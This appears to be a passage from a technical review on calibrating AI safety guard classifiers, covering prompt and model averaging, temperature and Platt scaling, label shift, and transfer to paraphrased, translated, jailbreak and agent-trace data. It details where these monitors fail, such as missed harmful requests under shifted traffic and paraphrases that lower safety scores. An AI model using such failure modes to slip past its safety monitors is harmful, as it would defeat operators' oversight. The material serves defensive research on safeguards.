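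The gain depended on the balance of safe and unsafe scenes in each batch. In batches of 128 with only 10% unsafe scenes, the same model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes) was 72.8%, so the improvement disappeared. In batches with only unsafe scenes, it flagged 61% of them, and a combination of two models flagged only about half. The guard would therefore miss many harmful requests if an operator's traffic suddenly filled with them.

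Barrios and Barrios also tried a separate threshold for each request, which is relevant to the problem of prompts influencing the verdicts on responses. One of their benchmarks pairs every request with three safe and three unsafe images. Using the average score of those six images as the threshold raised mean balanced accuracy from 67.8% to 77.2%. Groups with the same mix of safe and unsafe images but unrelated requests reached only 70.3%, so most of the gain came from comparing images that share a request. A guard model could similarly compare several responses to the same prompt when a chatbot drafts more than one, but if all the drafts were harmless, the method would still label some of them unsafe.

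For contextual calibration, *UniGuard* includes a test on a 2026 guard model with unfamiliar task formats, which a later section compares with temperature scaling.

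## Does averaging over prompts or models improve calibration?

Averaging several scores for the same message usually improves calibration if the individual scores are overconfident, and it needs no labels. In the most relevant test, Weng and colleagues cut the average ECE from 23.1 points to 13.6 by averaging over 15 wordings of the instruction. But this takes 15 model runs per message, and a correction fitted to a single prompt did better on familiar data and needed only one run. Nearly all the evidence comes from general-purpose models and other classification tasks, because researchers have barely tested averaging on guard models.

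### What can be averaged, and what it costs

An operator can get several scores for one message by changing the instruction, the order of the answer options, the message itself or the model.

| What varies | Model runs per message | What averaging can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | One per wording | Quirks of a particular wording |
| Order of the answer options | Two, for two options | A preference for one letter or position |
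| Wording of the message | One per paraphrase, plus the runs that write the paraphrases | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Guard model | One per model, with every model in memory | Mistakes that only some of the models make |

Averaging need not slow down a verdict much, because the runs can happen in parallel, but the total compute rises in proportion to the number of runs. Paraphrasing the message takes the most compute, because another model has to write whole sentences, while the guard model only has to produce one label token. A paraphrase can also soften or remove the harm in the original message.

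Guard models pose a problem for the first two options. Developers usually train them with one fixed instruction, so rewording it may make their scores worse. Many guard models also answer with the words "safe" and "unsafe", so there are no letters to swap.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose three wordings of an instruction produce probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 that the same message is unsafe. The average probability is 0.76. Averaging the corresponding log-odds (4.60, 3.89 and −0.85) instead gives 2.55, which converts back to a probability of 0.93.

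The results differ because the log-odds scale stretches the range near 0 and 1, so very confident scores have more influence on the average. If the first wording gave 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the average probability would still be 0.76, but the log-odds average would rise to 0.98. One extreme score can therefore dominate the log-odds average, which is a drawback when the model is overconfident.

Averaging log-odds works better than averaging probabilities when the error is a constant shift in log-odds. If listing "unsafe" first adds d to the log-odds and listing it last subtracts d, averaging the log-odds over both orders removes d exactly, while averaging the probabilities removes it only approximately.

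Scores can also be combined by taking the median or by dropping outliers before averaging, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes. The median of the three scores above is 0.98, which doesn't reflect their disagreement at all. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, also lists majority voting and weighted averages. Learning the weights usually takes labelled data, and an operator who has labels could use them to fit a correction directly.

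### Why averaging lowers confidence

With two labels, averaging probabilities gives a lower confidence than the scores' average confidence only when the scores fall on different sides of 50%. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for "unsafe" average 0.90, the same as their average confidence. If the third score is 0.15 instead, its confidence is still 85%, but now in "safe", and the average score drops to 0.67.

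Averaging helps calibration if models make more mistakes on messages where their scores differ, and Weng and colleagues found that they do. They sorted inputs by how much the unsafe probability varied across wordings. The most variable tenth had a higher error rate than the least variable tenth for all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

Averaging does not correct errors that all the scores share. If a classifier gives a harmful prompt an unsafe probability of 1% under every wording of its instructions, the average is also 1%. Guard models trained on similar data, for instance, can also share a blind spot, and their agreement then looks like strong evidence when it isn't.

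The NLL of the average probability is never worse than the average NLL of the individual scores, because the logarithm is concave. It can still be worse than the NLL of the best individual score, and there is no such guarantee for ECE.

### Averages of calibrated scores are underconfident

Suppose three guard models each give every verdict 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that half the messages are harmful and that the models err independently. The table shows the effect of averaging their probabilities.

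| Verdicts | Share of messages | Confidence of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 60% | 80% |

The combined classifier is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models, but its ECE is 19.2 points, while each model's was zero. Agreement between independent models is evidence that the verdict is right, and a plain average does not account for it.

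In this example, averaging the log-odds and then dividing by T = 1/3 gives exactly the right probabilities. But if the three models always made the same mistakes, the average would already be calibrated and this correction would make it badly overconfident. Real guard models probably fall between these extremes, so an operator needs labelled examples to fit a temperature to the average.

Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that averaging the probabilities of calibrated classifiers produces an underconfident classifier if averaging makes the verdicts more accurate, at least when the members have the same level of confidence on the same inputs. This happens because an average of probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. They also found this underconfidence in experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories,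 and recommend calibrating the combined prediction instead of its members.

Averaging can reduce calibration error when the individual models are overconfident. If the three guard models above stated a confidence of 95% but were still right 80% of the time, each would have an ECE of 15 points, and their average would have an ECE of 9 points. The average would no longer be overconfident, but it would be somewhat underconfident.

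Results from other fields differ on how much temperature scaling helps after averaging. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used groups of neural networks to forecast El Niño, and the groups had a worse ECE than almost all of their members until temperature scaling corrected the groups' underconfidence. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that averaging consistently improved calibration, but adding temperature scaling afterward helped only sometimes. The size of the correction probably depends on how overconfident the members were.

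Fitting one temperature after averaging is also safer than fitting a separate one for each member, because scaling the average never changes the final label. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling the members first can change it. Suppose two guard models give a message unsafe probabilities of 90% and 15%. The average is 52.5%, so the label is "unsafe". Scaling only the first model with T = 3 lowers its probability to 68%, which lowers the average to 41% and changes the label to "safe".

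### Prompt order and wording in Safety-Flag

Hu tested how much the prompt affects a model's errors, using four of the general-purpose chat models from *Safety-Flag* on three datasets. Hu swapped the letters of the two options (originally A for flagging and B for not flagging) and, separately, reworded the instruction while keeping the order.

Swapping the letters reversed the dominant error in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, from wrongly flagging harmless items to missing harmful ones or the reverse. All four reversals came from Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

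| Model | Dataset | False alarms / misses, original order | False alarms / misses, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% |

In every row, Gemma-2-9B flagged more items when A meant "flag" and OLMo-2-7B flagged more when B did, so each model seems to favor that letter. A temperature fitted to one assignment of letters would not correct this preference, because the preference shifts the score and temperature only rescales it.

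Rewording the instruction changed which type of error was more common in only one of the 12 combinations, OLMo-2-7B on XSTest, where both error rates were fairly low. The error rates were not stable, though. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts with the original instruction and 49% with the reworded one.

Hu did not average the scores from the two orders. Averaging them would cancel a preference for one letter using little compute and, unlike batch calibration, without requiring a balanced batch. Averaging probably matters less for guard models that answer in words, although Hu didn't run this test on any guard model.

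### Averaging over fifteen instructions

Weng and colleagues ran the closest published test of prompt averaging for safety classification. They wrote 15 versions of an instruction that asks whether an image, or an image with text, is unsafe. Five versions asked for only a label, five allowed a short explanation after the label, and five allowed formatted text after it. The label always came first so that the researchers could read its probability from the first token.

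The unsafe probability for the same input varied across the 15 prompt versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation came from rewording within the three groups, and much less came from differences in what the model was allowed to write after the label.

The average of the 15 probabilities had a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a lower ECE in 10. This comparison favored the single prompt, because the researchers picked it using the test labels, which an operator would not have. The average also had a lower NLL than batch calibration of a single reference prompt in all 14 combinations.

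Averaging did less well than methods that use labels. The table shows mean results across the seven models on the UnsafeBench test set. For the last two rows, the researchers fitted corrections on the benchmark's training data, choosing among temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

| Method | Runs per input | NLL | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference prompt, uncorrected | 1 | 1.22 | 21.2 |
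| Average of 15 prompts, uncorrected | 15 | 0.62 | 10.9 |
| Best prompt and correction, chosen together | 1 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Average of 15 prompts, corrected | 15 | 0.57 | 4.9 |

Averaging halved the ECE, but fitting a correction to one well-chosen prompt reduced it by four fifths with a single run. Once both had a fitted correction, the single prompt had a lower NLL than the average did for all seven models. On the second benchmark, without any refitting, the average did better than the single prompt, so averaging may be more useful when the data change.

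An operator can get much of the benefit with fewer than 15 prompts. Averaging over three typically gave 60% of the NLL improvement that all 15 gave over a typical single prompt, five gave 76% and seven gave 83%. The choice of prompts mattered somewhat, since about 91% of the possible sets of three, but not all, had a lower NLL than the reference prompt.

The averaged probabilities were still not good. On the second benchmark, their average NLL was 0.74, worse than the 0.69 of a classifier that always returns 50%. Always returning 40.3%, the share of unsafe items in the training data, gave a lower average ECE than averaging over prompts on both benchmarks, though a constant cannot tell safe inputs from unsafe ones.

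### Prompt averaging on other tasks

Work on other tasks also supports averaging over prompts, with some exceptions. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested models that control robots and averaged their confidence over 20 rewordings of each command. Calibration error generally fell as the number of rewordings grew. The result held after a change to the prompt that generated the rewordings.

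*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) included a hate-speech dataset, which is closer to moderation. Averaging improved calibration overall. Adding more prompt templates lowered calibration error for models fine-tuned in the ordinary way but raised it for models fine-tuned with worked examples in their prompts.

An average can also remain overconfident, as it did when *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts* (2024) combined the answers to several prompts to find factual errors in texts. The prompts presumably shared too many errors for averaging alone to correct the overconfidence. Platt scaling brought the ECE of the combined predictions below 7 points.

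### Training a guard model on its own paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning*, published in November 2025, moves the averaging into training. The method changes the guard model's weights, so it isn't a post-hoc correction. It doesn't need labels, and the trained model runs only once per message.

Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and scored each paraphrase with a guard model. Llama Guard 3, for instance, often gave different labels to responses that meant the same thing. They then combined the scores for each set of paraphrases into one target and fine-tuned the guard model to score every paraphrase close to that target.

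The choice of target mattered. Across the six guard models in the study, training toward the plain mean left the average ECE at 27.3 points, and training toward the median raised it to 28.7. Both targets also lowered accuracy slightly, and training toward the mean shifted scores toward "safe".

Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a more cautious target. They used the 25th percentile of the safety scores when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the others, so that these outliers could not pull the target up. They used the 75th percentile when a few looked much less safe, and the 40th when the scores were roughly symmetric. The average ECE fell to 24.2 points.

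The table compares this training with temperature scaling on the BeaverTails dataset. Values are ECE in percentage points.

| Guard model (2024) | Original | Temperature scaling only | Paraphrase training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
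| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

The text of the paper gives the reduction for the Llama Guard models as 35–40%, but the table implies 35% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, which is still a large gain. Temperature scaling alone did slightly better on both Llama Guard models and much better on ShieldGemma, and it takes far less work if labels are available. Training worsened the calibration of both Granite Guardian models. Adding temperature scaling fixed this for the larger model, but the smaller one's ECE stayed above its original value.

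The comparison probably understates how much temperature scaling can help. The fitted T was exactly 5.0 for the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, apparently the upper limit of the search, so a higher T might have lowered their NLL further.

Unlike temperature scaling, training has the advantage that it can change the labels, including those that flip when the text is paraphrased. Training raised the accuracy of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 72.5% to 74.6%. At the 50% threshold, the share of this model's "unsafe" verdicts that at least one paraphrase reversed fell from 59% to 50%, but the share for "safe" verdicts rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. The share for "unsafe" verdicts fell for all six guard models, and the share for "safe" verdicts rose for five of them.

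The quality of the paraphrases is a weak point. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were equivalent. Stricter settings raised this above 90%, but the model then rejected most valid paraphrases. In one of the paper's examples, a demand to exclude people with mental disabilities from society became a recommendation made "for their own protection", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Part of that rise may reflect a change in meaning, and an operator who averaged over paraphrases while screening messages would face the same problem.

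### Combining several guard models

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) labels training data by combining the verdicts of three guard models, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts and the other two models have two each, so there are 12 possible combinations. The paper uses labelled examples to measure how often content was actually unsafe for each combination, then groups the combinations into five levels.

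| Level | Unsafe share, requests | Unsafe share, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

This amounts to a simple recalibration of a group of guard models. It works much like isotonic regression, but uses patterns of verdicts instead of scores. It needs no logits, so it would also work with commercial services that return only a label. The researchers measured the five shares on the same examples they used to form the groups, so the shares may look a little cleaner than they would on new data. An operator would have to measure them again on their own traffic.

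Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained copies of a network, have had one small test in content safety. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters that scores text in five harm categories. They averaged the temperature-scaled probabilities of two or three versions trained with different settings. On adversarial Polish prompts, the Brier score was 0.075 for the single model, 0.070 for two versions and 0.071 for three.

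The gain may have come from the temperature scaling. Górski and colleagues report that scaling lowered the single model's Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068, which is better than either ensemble's score, although the two results may not cover exactly the same prompts. Scaling also raised the single model's ECE from 9.2 points to 10.7, so a better Brier score here doesn't show better calibration. They don't report the ensembles' ECE. The ensemble also failed to improve classification on four other Polish datasets.

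## Does a correction fitted on one dataset hold on another?

A correction usually loses much of its benefit on a new dataset, and sometimes it makes calibration worse. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard model on a small dataset and applied it to all the other datasets. On the other prompt datasets, average ECE changed by less than a point. On responses, it fell for eight of the nine guard models, but by at most 3.3 points. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the target dataset worked much better.

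### Three ways the data can change

A correction stays accurate on a new dataset only if messages with a given score are harmful as often there as in the data used to fit it. That rate can change if the inputs, the share of harmful messages, or the definition of harm changes.

The inputs change when, for example, users write in another language or an operator uses a guard model on a new kind of text. The effect on calibration can be large. *UniGuard* reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2.1 and 9.3 points on eight ordinary prompt and response tests, but between 39.5 and 49.2 on records of AI agents' actions and on cases with custom safety policies.

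The share of harmful messages also differs between benchmarks and real traffic. Researchers often build test sets that are about half harmful, while an ordinary chatbot may receive one harmful message in a hundred. If nothing else changes, this difference is called label shift and has a simple correction.

If the people who labelled the fitting data followed different rules from the operator's, the data reflects a different definition of harm. Górski and colleagues saw this with their Polish classifier. With the same settings, it flagged 5.5% of the texts labelled safe in their own validation data and 85.5% of the posts labelled harmless in BAN-PL, a dataset from the Polish social site Wykop.pl. The BAN-PL posts were labelled harmless because moderators had left them online, but many contain swearing and insults. The classifier is trained to flag vulgar language, so most of these flags are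 correct under its own definition.

A new correction can adapt a classifier to a changed definition of unsafe content only if the classifier's score still ranks messages well under the new definition. If an operator permits swearing but not threats, and the guard model gives both the same score, no correction based only on that score can separate them.

### Correcting for the share of harmful messages

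Bayes' rule splits the odds that a message is harmful into two factors. One is how much more often its score occurs among harmful messages than among benign ones. The other is the ratio of harmful to benign messages in the traffic. Label shift changes only the ratio, so the correction replaces the old ratio with the new one. If s is a calibrated log-odds score, π_fit is the harmful share of the fitting data and π_use is the share in use, then

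s′ = s + ln[π_use/(1 − π_use)] − ln[π_fit/(1 − π_fit)]

Suppose a guard model is calibrated on balanced data and gives a message an unsafe probability of 90%, a log-odds score of 2.20. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the correction subtracts 4.60 from the score. The new score is −2.40, or a probability of about 8%.

Suppose a guard model flags 90% of harmful messages and 10% of benign ones. If half the messages in a dataset are harmful, 90% of its flags are correct. If 100 out of 10,000 are harmful, it flags 90 harmful messages and 990 benign ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

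The table shows the effect on four probabilities. The 13% column matches the harmful share of ToxicChat's real user prompts.

| Probability calibrated on balanced data | 13% of traffic harmful | 1% of traffic harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 57% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Because the correction adds the same constant to every score, an operator who has fitted Platt scaling can add it to the intercept b.

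The formula assumes that harmful and benign messages each have the same score distribution in deployment as in the fitting data. Benchmarks often break this assumption because they contain difficult benign prompts. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to look dangerous, while real users mostly ask for things such as recipes and help with code. If 1% of messages are harmful and real benign messages score 90% only a tenth as often as the benchmark's do, a message with that score has about a 48% chance of being harmful, while the formula gives 8%.

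Górski and colleagues cite figures that allow a rough check on real traffic. On a Polish test set in which 43.7% of prompts are harmful, Qwen3Guard's F1 and false-alarm rate imply that about 86% of its flags were correct. On 3,000 real prompts from Polish users, the developers behind Sójka, a competing Polish classifier, found that 11.4% of Qwen3Guard's flags were correct. If about 2.2% of those prompts were harmful, roughly the share that Sójka correctly flagged, label shift (the change in the share of harmful prompts) would by itself lower the figure to 15%. For HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish guard model, the same calculation predicts 19%, and Sójka's developers found 31.6%. Label shift therefore explains most of the drop for both models, though these estimates are too rough to replace a measurement.

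The formula also reduces the number of messages an operator has to label. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 100 messages will contain about one harmful example, which is too few to fit a slope. The operator can instead collect more harmful examples, fit Platt scaling on a roughly balanced set, and then shift the intercept to match the real share of harmful traffic. The harmful examples need to be typical of those in the traffic. If the operator finds them by reviewing only messages with high scores, the set will lack the harmful messages that the guard model missed, and the corrected probabilities will be wrong.

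Estimating the share itself takes a larger random sample, but each message in it needs only a label. With 1,000 messages and a true share of 1%, the estimate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. Across that range, the 8% in the example could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 13%.

### One temperature for every dataset

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest because it is small, with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and used the same temperature on all the other datasets. The table shows average ECE in points before and after scaling. The averages over six prompt datasets exclude XSTest and are calculated from the published results for each dataset.

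| Guard model (2023–2024) | XSTest (fitting data) | Six other prompt datasets | Four response datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 20.5 → 9.4 | 29.8 → 29.1 | 22.7 → 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.2 → 11.1 | 24.7 → 24.0 | 23.2 → 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 → 11.5 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 24.0 → 22.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 23.5 → 18.7 | 22.6 → 23.5 | 26.1 → 24.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 18.6 → 11.4 | 22.5 → 23.5 | 19.4 → 18.9 |
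| WildGuard | 5.0 → 4.2 | 16.0 → 15.6 | 18.8 → 18.3 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 28.0 → 26.2 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 17.8 → 14.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 → 14.5 |

On prompts, the temperature fitted on XSTest helped on XSTest but had almost no effect on the other six datasets, where three guard models improved slightly and three got slightly worse. The published prompt averages look better because they include XSTest. For the original Llama Guard, the average gain is 2.2 points, mostly from an 11-point gain on XSTest.

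The results on responses are better but depend heavily on one dataset. Llama Guard 2's ECE on HarmBench's 596 responses fell from 24.9 points to 14.1, but its average ECE over the other three response datasets stayed at 22.6. Llama Guard 3's improvement also comes entirely from the HarmBench responses.

MD-Judge's calibration got worse on all four response datasets. It wasn't already overconfident, so a temperature above 1 would make it underconfident. MD-Judge and the two HarmBench classifiers judge only responses, but XSTest supplies only prompts, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted temperatures for these three classifiers.

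Liu and colleagues take the gains as confirmation that the guard models are overconfident across datasets. That is true of most of them, but the amount of overconfidence varies, seemingly in part because the datasets differ in how much of their content is harmful. XSTest, on which the temperature was fitted, is 44% harmful. On the two mixed datasets that are mostly benign, ToxicChat and the WildGuardMix responses, that temperature raised ECE in 10 of 15 cases. On the six other mixed datasets, which are 31% to 65% harmful, it raised ECE in 10 of 45.

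Even a temperature fitted on one dataset can fail on another if the share of harmful items differs. The original Llama Guard was about 72% accurate on the WildGuardMix prompts, 44% of which are harmful, because it missed most of the harmful prompts but flagged few benign ones. With the same error rates and a harmful share of 13%, it would be 90% accurate, so a temperature that lowered its average confidence to 72% would make its confidence much too low.

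### What 100 examples from the right dataset add

Liu and colleagues also fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guards on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data and compared them with the XSTest temperatures on WildGuardMix's test data. Values are ECE in points.

| Guard model | Prompts, uncorrected | Prompts, T from XSTest | Prompts, T from WildGuardMix | Responses, uncorrected | Responses, T from XSTest | Responses, T from WildGuardMix |
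|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The temperature fitted on WildGuardMix calibrated the models better than the one fitted on XSTest in all six comparisons. On prompts, the XSTest temperature achieved at most 30% of the improvement from the WildGuardMix temperature, and on responses it made calibration worse for two of the three models. A smaller sample of matching data was therefore more useful than the 450 examples in XSTest.

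Even so, 16 to 20 points of error remained on prompts, far more than remained after scaling for the general-purpose chat models in Hu's test of familiar data. About 93% of the original Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on the WildGuardMix prompts were correct, but only about 67% of its "safe" verdicts were. Temperature scaling may have left so much error because it lowers confidence in both kinds of verdict, when only the "safe" ones need a large reduction. Platt scaling adds an intercept that could treat them differently, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. They also searched only temperatures up to 5, and Hu's chat models needed up to 9.

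### Why the fitting data must contain safe text

In a report published by the Polish company Billennium in August 2026, Górski and colleagues claim that temperature scaling carries over to new data but Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not. Their classifier is a small text encoder, not an LLM guard, and gives a separate probability for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts written mostly as direct commands to a chatbot.

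An early version of the classifier was badly underconfident on these prompts. The average probability it gave to crime-related texts fell from 0.83 on validation data to 0.19 on Gadzi Język, with similar drops for sexual content and self-harm. It still ranked the sexual and self-harm prompts well, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, so it appears to be an ideal case for recalibration.

The comparison between the methods is unequal, though. The table shows what Górski and colleagues fitted, the data they fitted it on, and the effect on macro F1 (the average F1 over the five categories).

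| Correction | Classifier version | Fitting data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.2 | Validation data | 0.178 | 0.218 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2 | Validation data | 0.178 | 0.216 |
| Thresholds only | 1.0 | 172 Gadzi Język prompts | 0.493 | 0.603 |
| Temperatures and thresholds | 1.0 | 172 Gadzi Język prompts | 0.493 | 0.699 |
| Temperatures and thresholds | 1.0 | Validation data | 0.493 | 0.496 |

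Platt scaling and isotonic regression were fitted on validation data and then applied to Gadzi Język. The successful temperatures were fitted on Gadzi Język itself, so they are evidence for fitting on the target data. When Górski and colleagues fitted temperatures and thresholds on validation data instead, macro F1 on Gadzi Język was about the same as with no correction, although the corrected score covers all 520 prompts and the uncorrected score covers 348. Temperature scaling therefore did not carry over either.

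The gain from 0.603 to 0.699 is also unlikely to come from better probabilities. Dividing a category's score by T and then applying a threshold gives the same labels as applying a different threshold to the original score, so temperatures could only help by changing which thresholds the search could reach. The published thresholds are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests that the search tried only those values. If so, no threshold it tried could flag a prompt whose probability was 0.1%, but a temperature of 4.3 raises that probability to 17%. The improvement may also be partly noise, because the 95% confidence interval for 0.699 runs from 0.493 to 0.797 and the vulgarity category has only four positive examples.

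With settings fitted on Gadzi Język, the classifier flagged all of the safe text in a separate test. Gadzi Język contains no safe text, and 505 of its 520 prompts count as crime, so a classifier can flag everything as crime and be wrong on only 15 prompts. The fitted settings did this by combining a temperature of 4.3 for crime with a threshold of 0.025. Safe text typically has a crime score of about −3.3, which the temperature turns into a probability of about 30%, far above the threshold.

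Górski and colleagues then refitted the same classifier on about half of a 4,522-item validation set that includes 1,741 safe texts. Its false-alarm rate on safe text fell to 5.5%, and its macro F1 on the other half of the set was 0.952. These results are somewhat inflated because the data came from the same sources as the training data and 4.7% of the texts also appeared in training. The temperature for crime fitted on this set was 0.65, which raises confidence, while the one fitted on Gadzi Język lowers it.

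Other methods also fail when all the fitting data comes from one class. If every example is harmful, Platt scaling can always lower its loss by raising the intercept, until it gives every message a probability near 100%. Isotonic regression gives every message exactly 100%. A harmful-only set such as SimpleSafetyTests is therefore unsuitable for fitting a correction.

### Paraphrases and translations

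Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested how well a Platt fit holds up when the wording of prompts changes but the meaning stays the same. They trained a classifier on the attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model rather than a guard model, to separate harmful from benign prompts in the BeaverTails dataset. They fitted Platt scaling to the classifier's scores on held-out BeaverTails prompts and applied it unchanged to paraphrases, machine translations and WildJailbreak, a separate dataset that includes adversarially worded prompts. They rewrote both harmful and benign prompts so that the rewriting itself couldn't reveal the label.

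| Test data | AUROC | ECE, uncorrected (points) | ECE, Platt scaling from BeaverTails (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 4.1 | 17.1 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| French | 0.778 | 23.2 | 12.3 |
| Japanese | 0.228 | 47.9 | 34.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6 | 14.6 |

The borrowed fit reduced ECE on five of the six changed datasets, usually by about half, a much better result than Liu and colleagues got with a borrowed temperature. Platt scaling's intercept may have helped, but the uncorrected errors were also larger and the type of score was different.

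On the English round trip, where a translation system had translated the prompts back into English, the Platt fit raised ECE from 4.1 points to 17.1. The uncorrected scores were already well calibrated, and the fit, which was meant to make overconfident scores less extreme, moderated them too much. Without labels, an operator could not have told this dataset from the five on which calibration improved.

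The methods in this reference that keep the order of the scores cannot fix the reversed ranking in the Japanese result. An AUROC of 0.228 means that the score usually ranked benign prompts above harmful ones. Luo and colleagues trace this to the translation system, which made the Japanese prompts unusually similar to one another.

To separate the effect of the share of harmful prompts from other changes, Luo and colleagues also gave harmful and benign prompts equal total weight in every dataset, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The uncorrected ECE on WildJailbreak fell from 36.6 points to 14.9, so the share of harmful prompts accounted for more than half of the error. The remaining 14.9 points must come from a change in the scores themselves.

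The equal weighting also made decision thresholds carry over between datasets. The best threshold from BeaverTails gave an F1 of 0.790 on the reweighted WildJailbreak data, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. Two other scores that Luo and colleagues tested still had much larger gaps after reweighting, so this result may not extend to every classifier.

Many operators choose a threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate, which requires only benign examples. Luo and colleagues did this with 500 safe BeaverTails prompts and a target of 1%. On new BeaverTails prompts, the false-alarm rate was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, it fell to 0.2%, and the threshold caught only 3% of harmful prompts, whereas one set on WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. A strict threshold depends on the few benign messages with the highest scores, and those are especially likely to differ between datasets.

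### Agent traces and custom policies

*UniGuard* compares post-hoc corrections with a method that calibrates the model during training. The researchers used a language model to rewrite 1,000 publicly available safety cases in several formats each, including multi-turn conversations and records of AI agents using tools. They fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on these texts and tested it on three benchmarks with formats it had not been trained on. ATBench contains agent records in a different layout. PolicyGuardBench tests whether the model can tell if an agent's actions break a written policy supplied with each example, and DynaBench does the same for conversations.

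The training method adds a calibration loss. For each text, the researchers compute r, the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. They compare r with the model's confidence c in its verdict on this text:

loss = 0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The loss is zero if c and r are within 5 percentage points of each other. Beyond that, it penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, because an overconfident mistake can let harmful content through without review.

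The researchers then compared this with three corrections applied to the model: temperature scaling fitted on their validation data, contextual calibration, and Thermometer, a 2024 method that trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature for each output. Values are expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

| Method | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
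| No calibration | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Calibration loss in training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE by more than a third, but it was still 18.5 points. Thermometer did much better, probably because the formats needed different amounts of scaling, which a single temperature can't provide. The calibration loss did best on all three benchmarks, but it beat Thermometer by only about 2 points on average and requires fine-tuning the guard model, which the post-hoc methods avoid.

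Contextual calibration beat temperature scaling on every benchmark, although it had done little for most of the older guard models. The fine-tuned model may favor one label on unfamiliar formats. If so, adding a constant of the right sign would help. *UniGuard* doesn't report the constant, so this explanation is hard to check.

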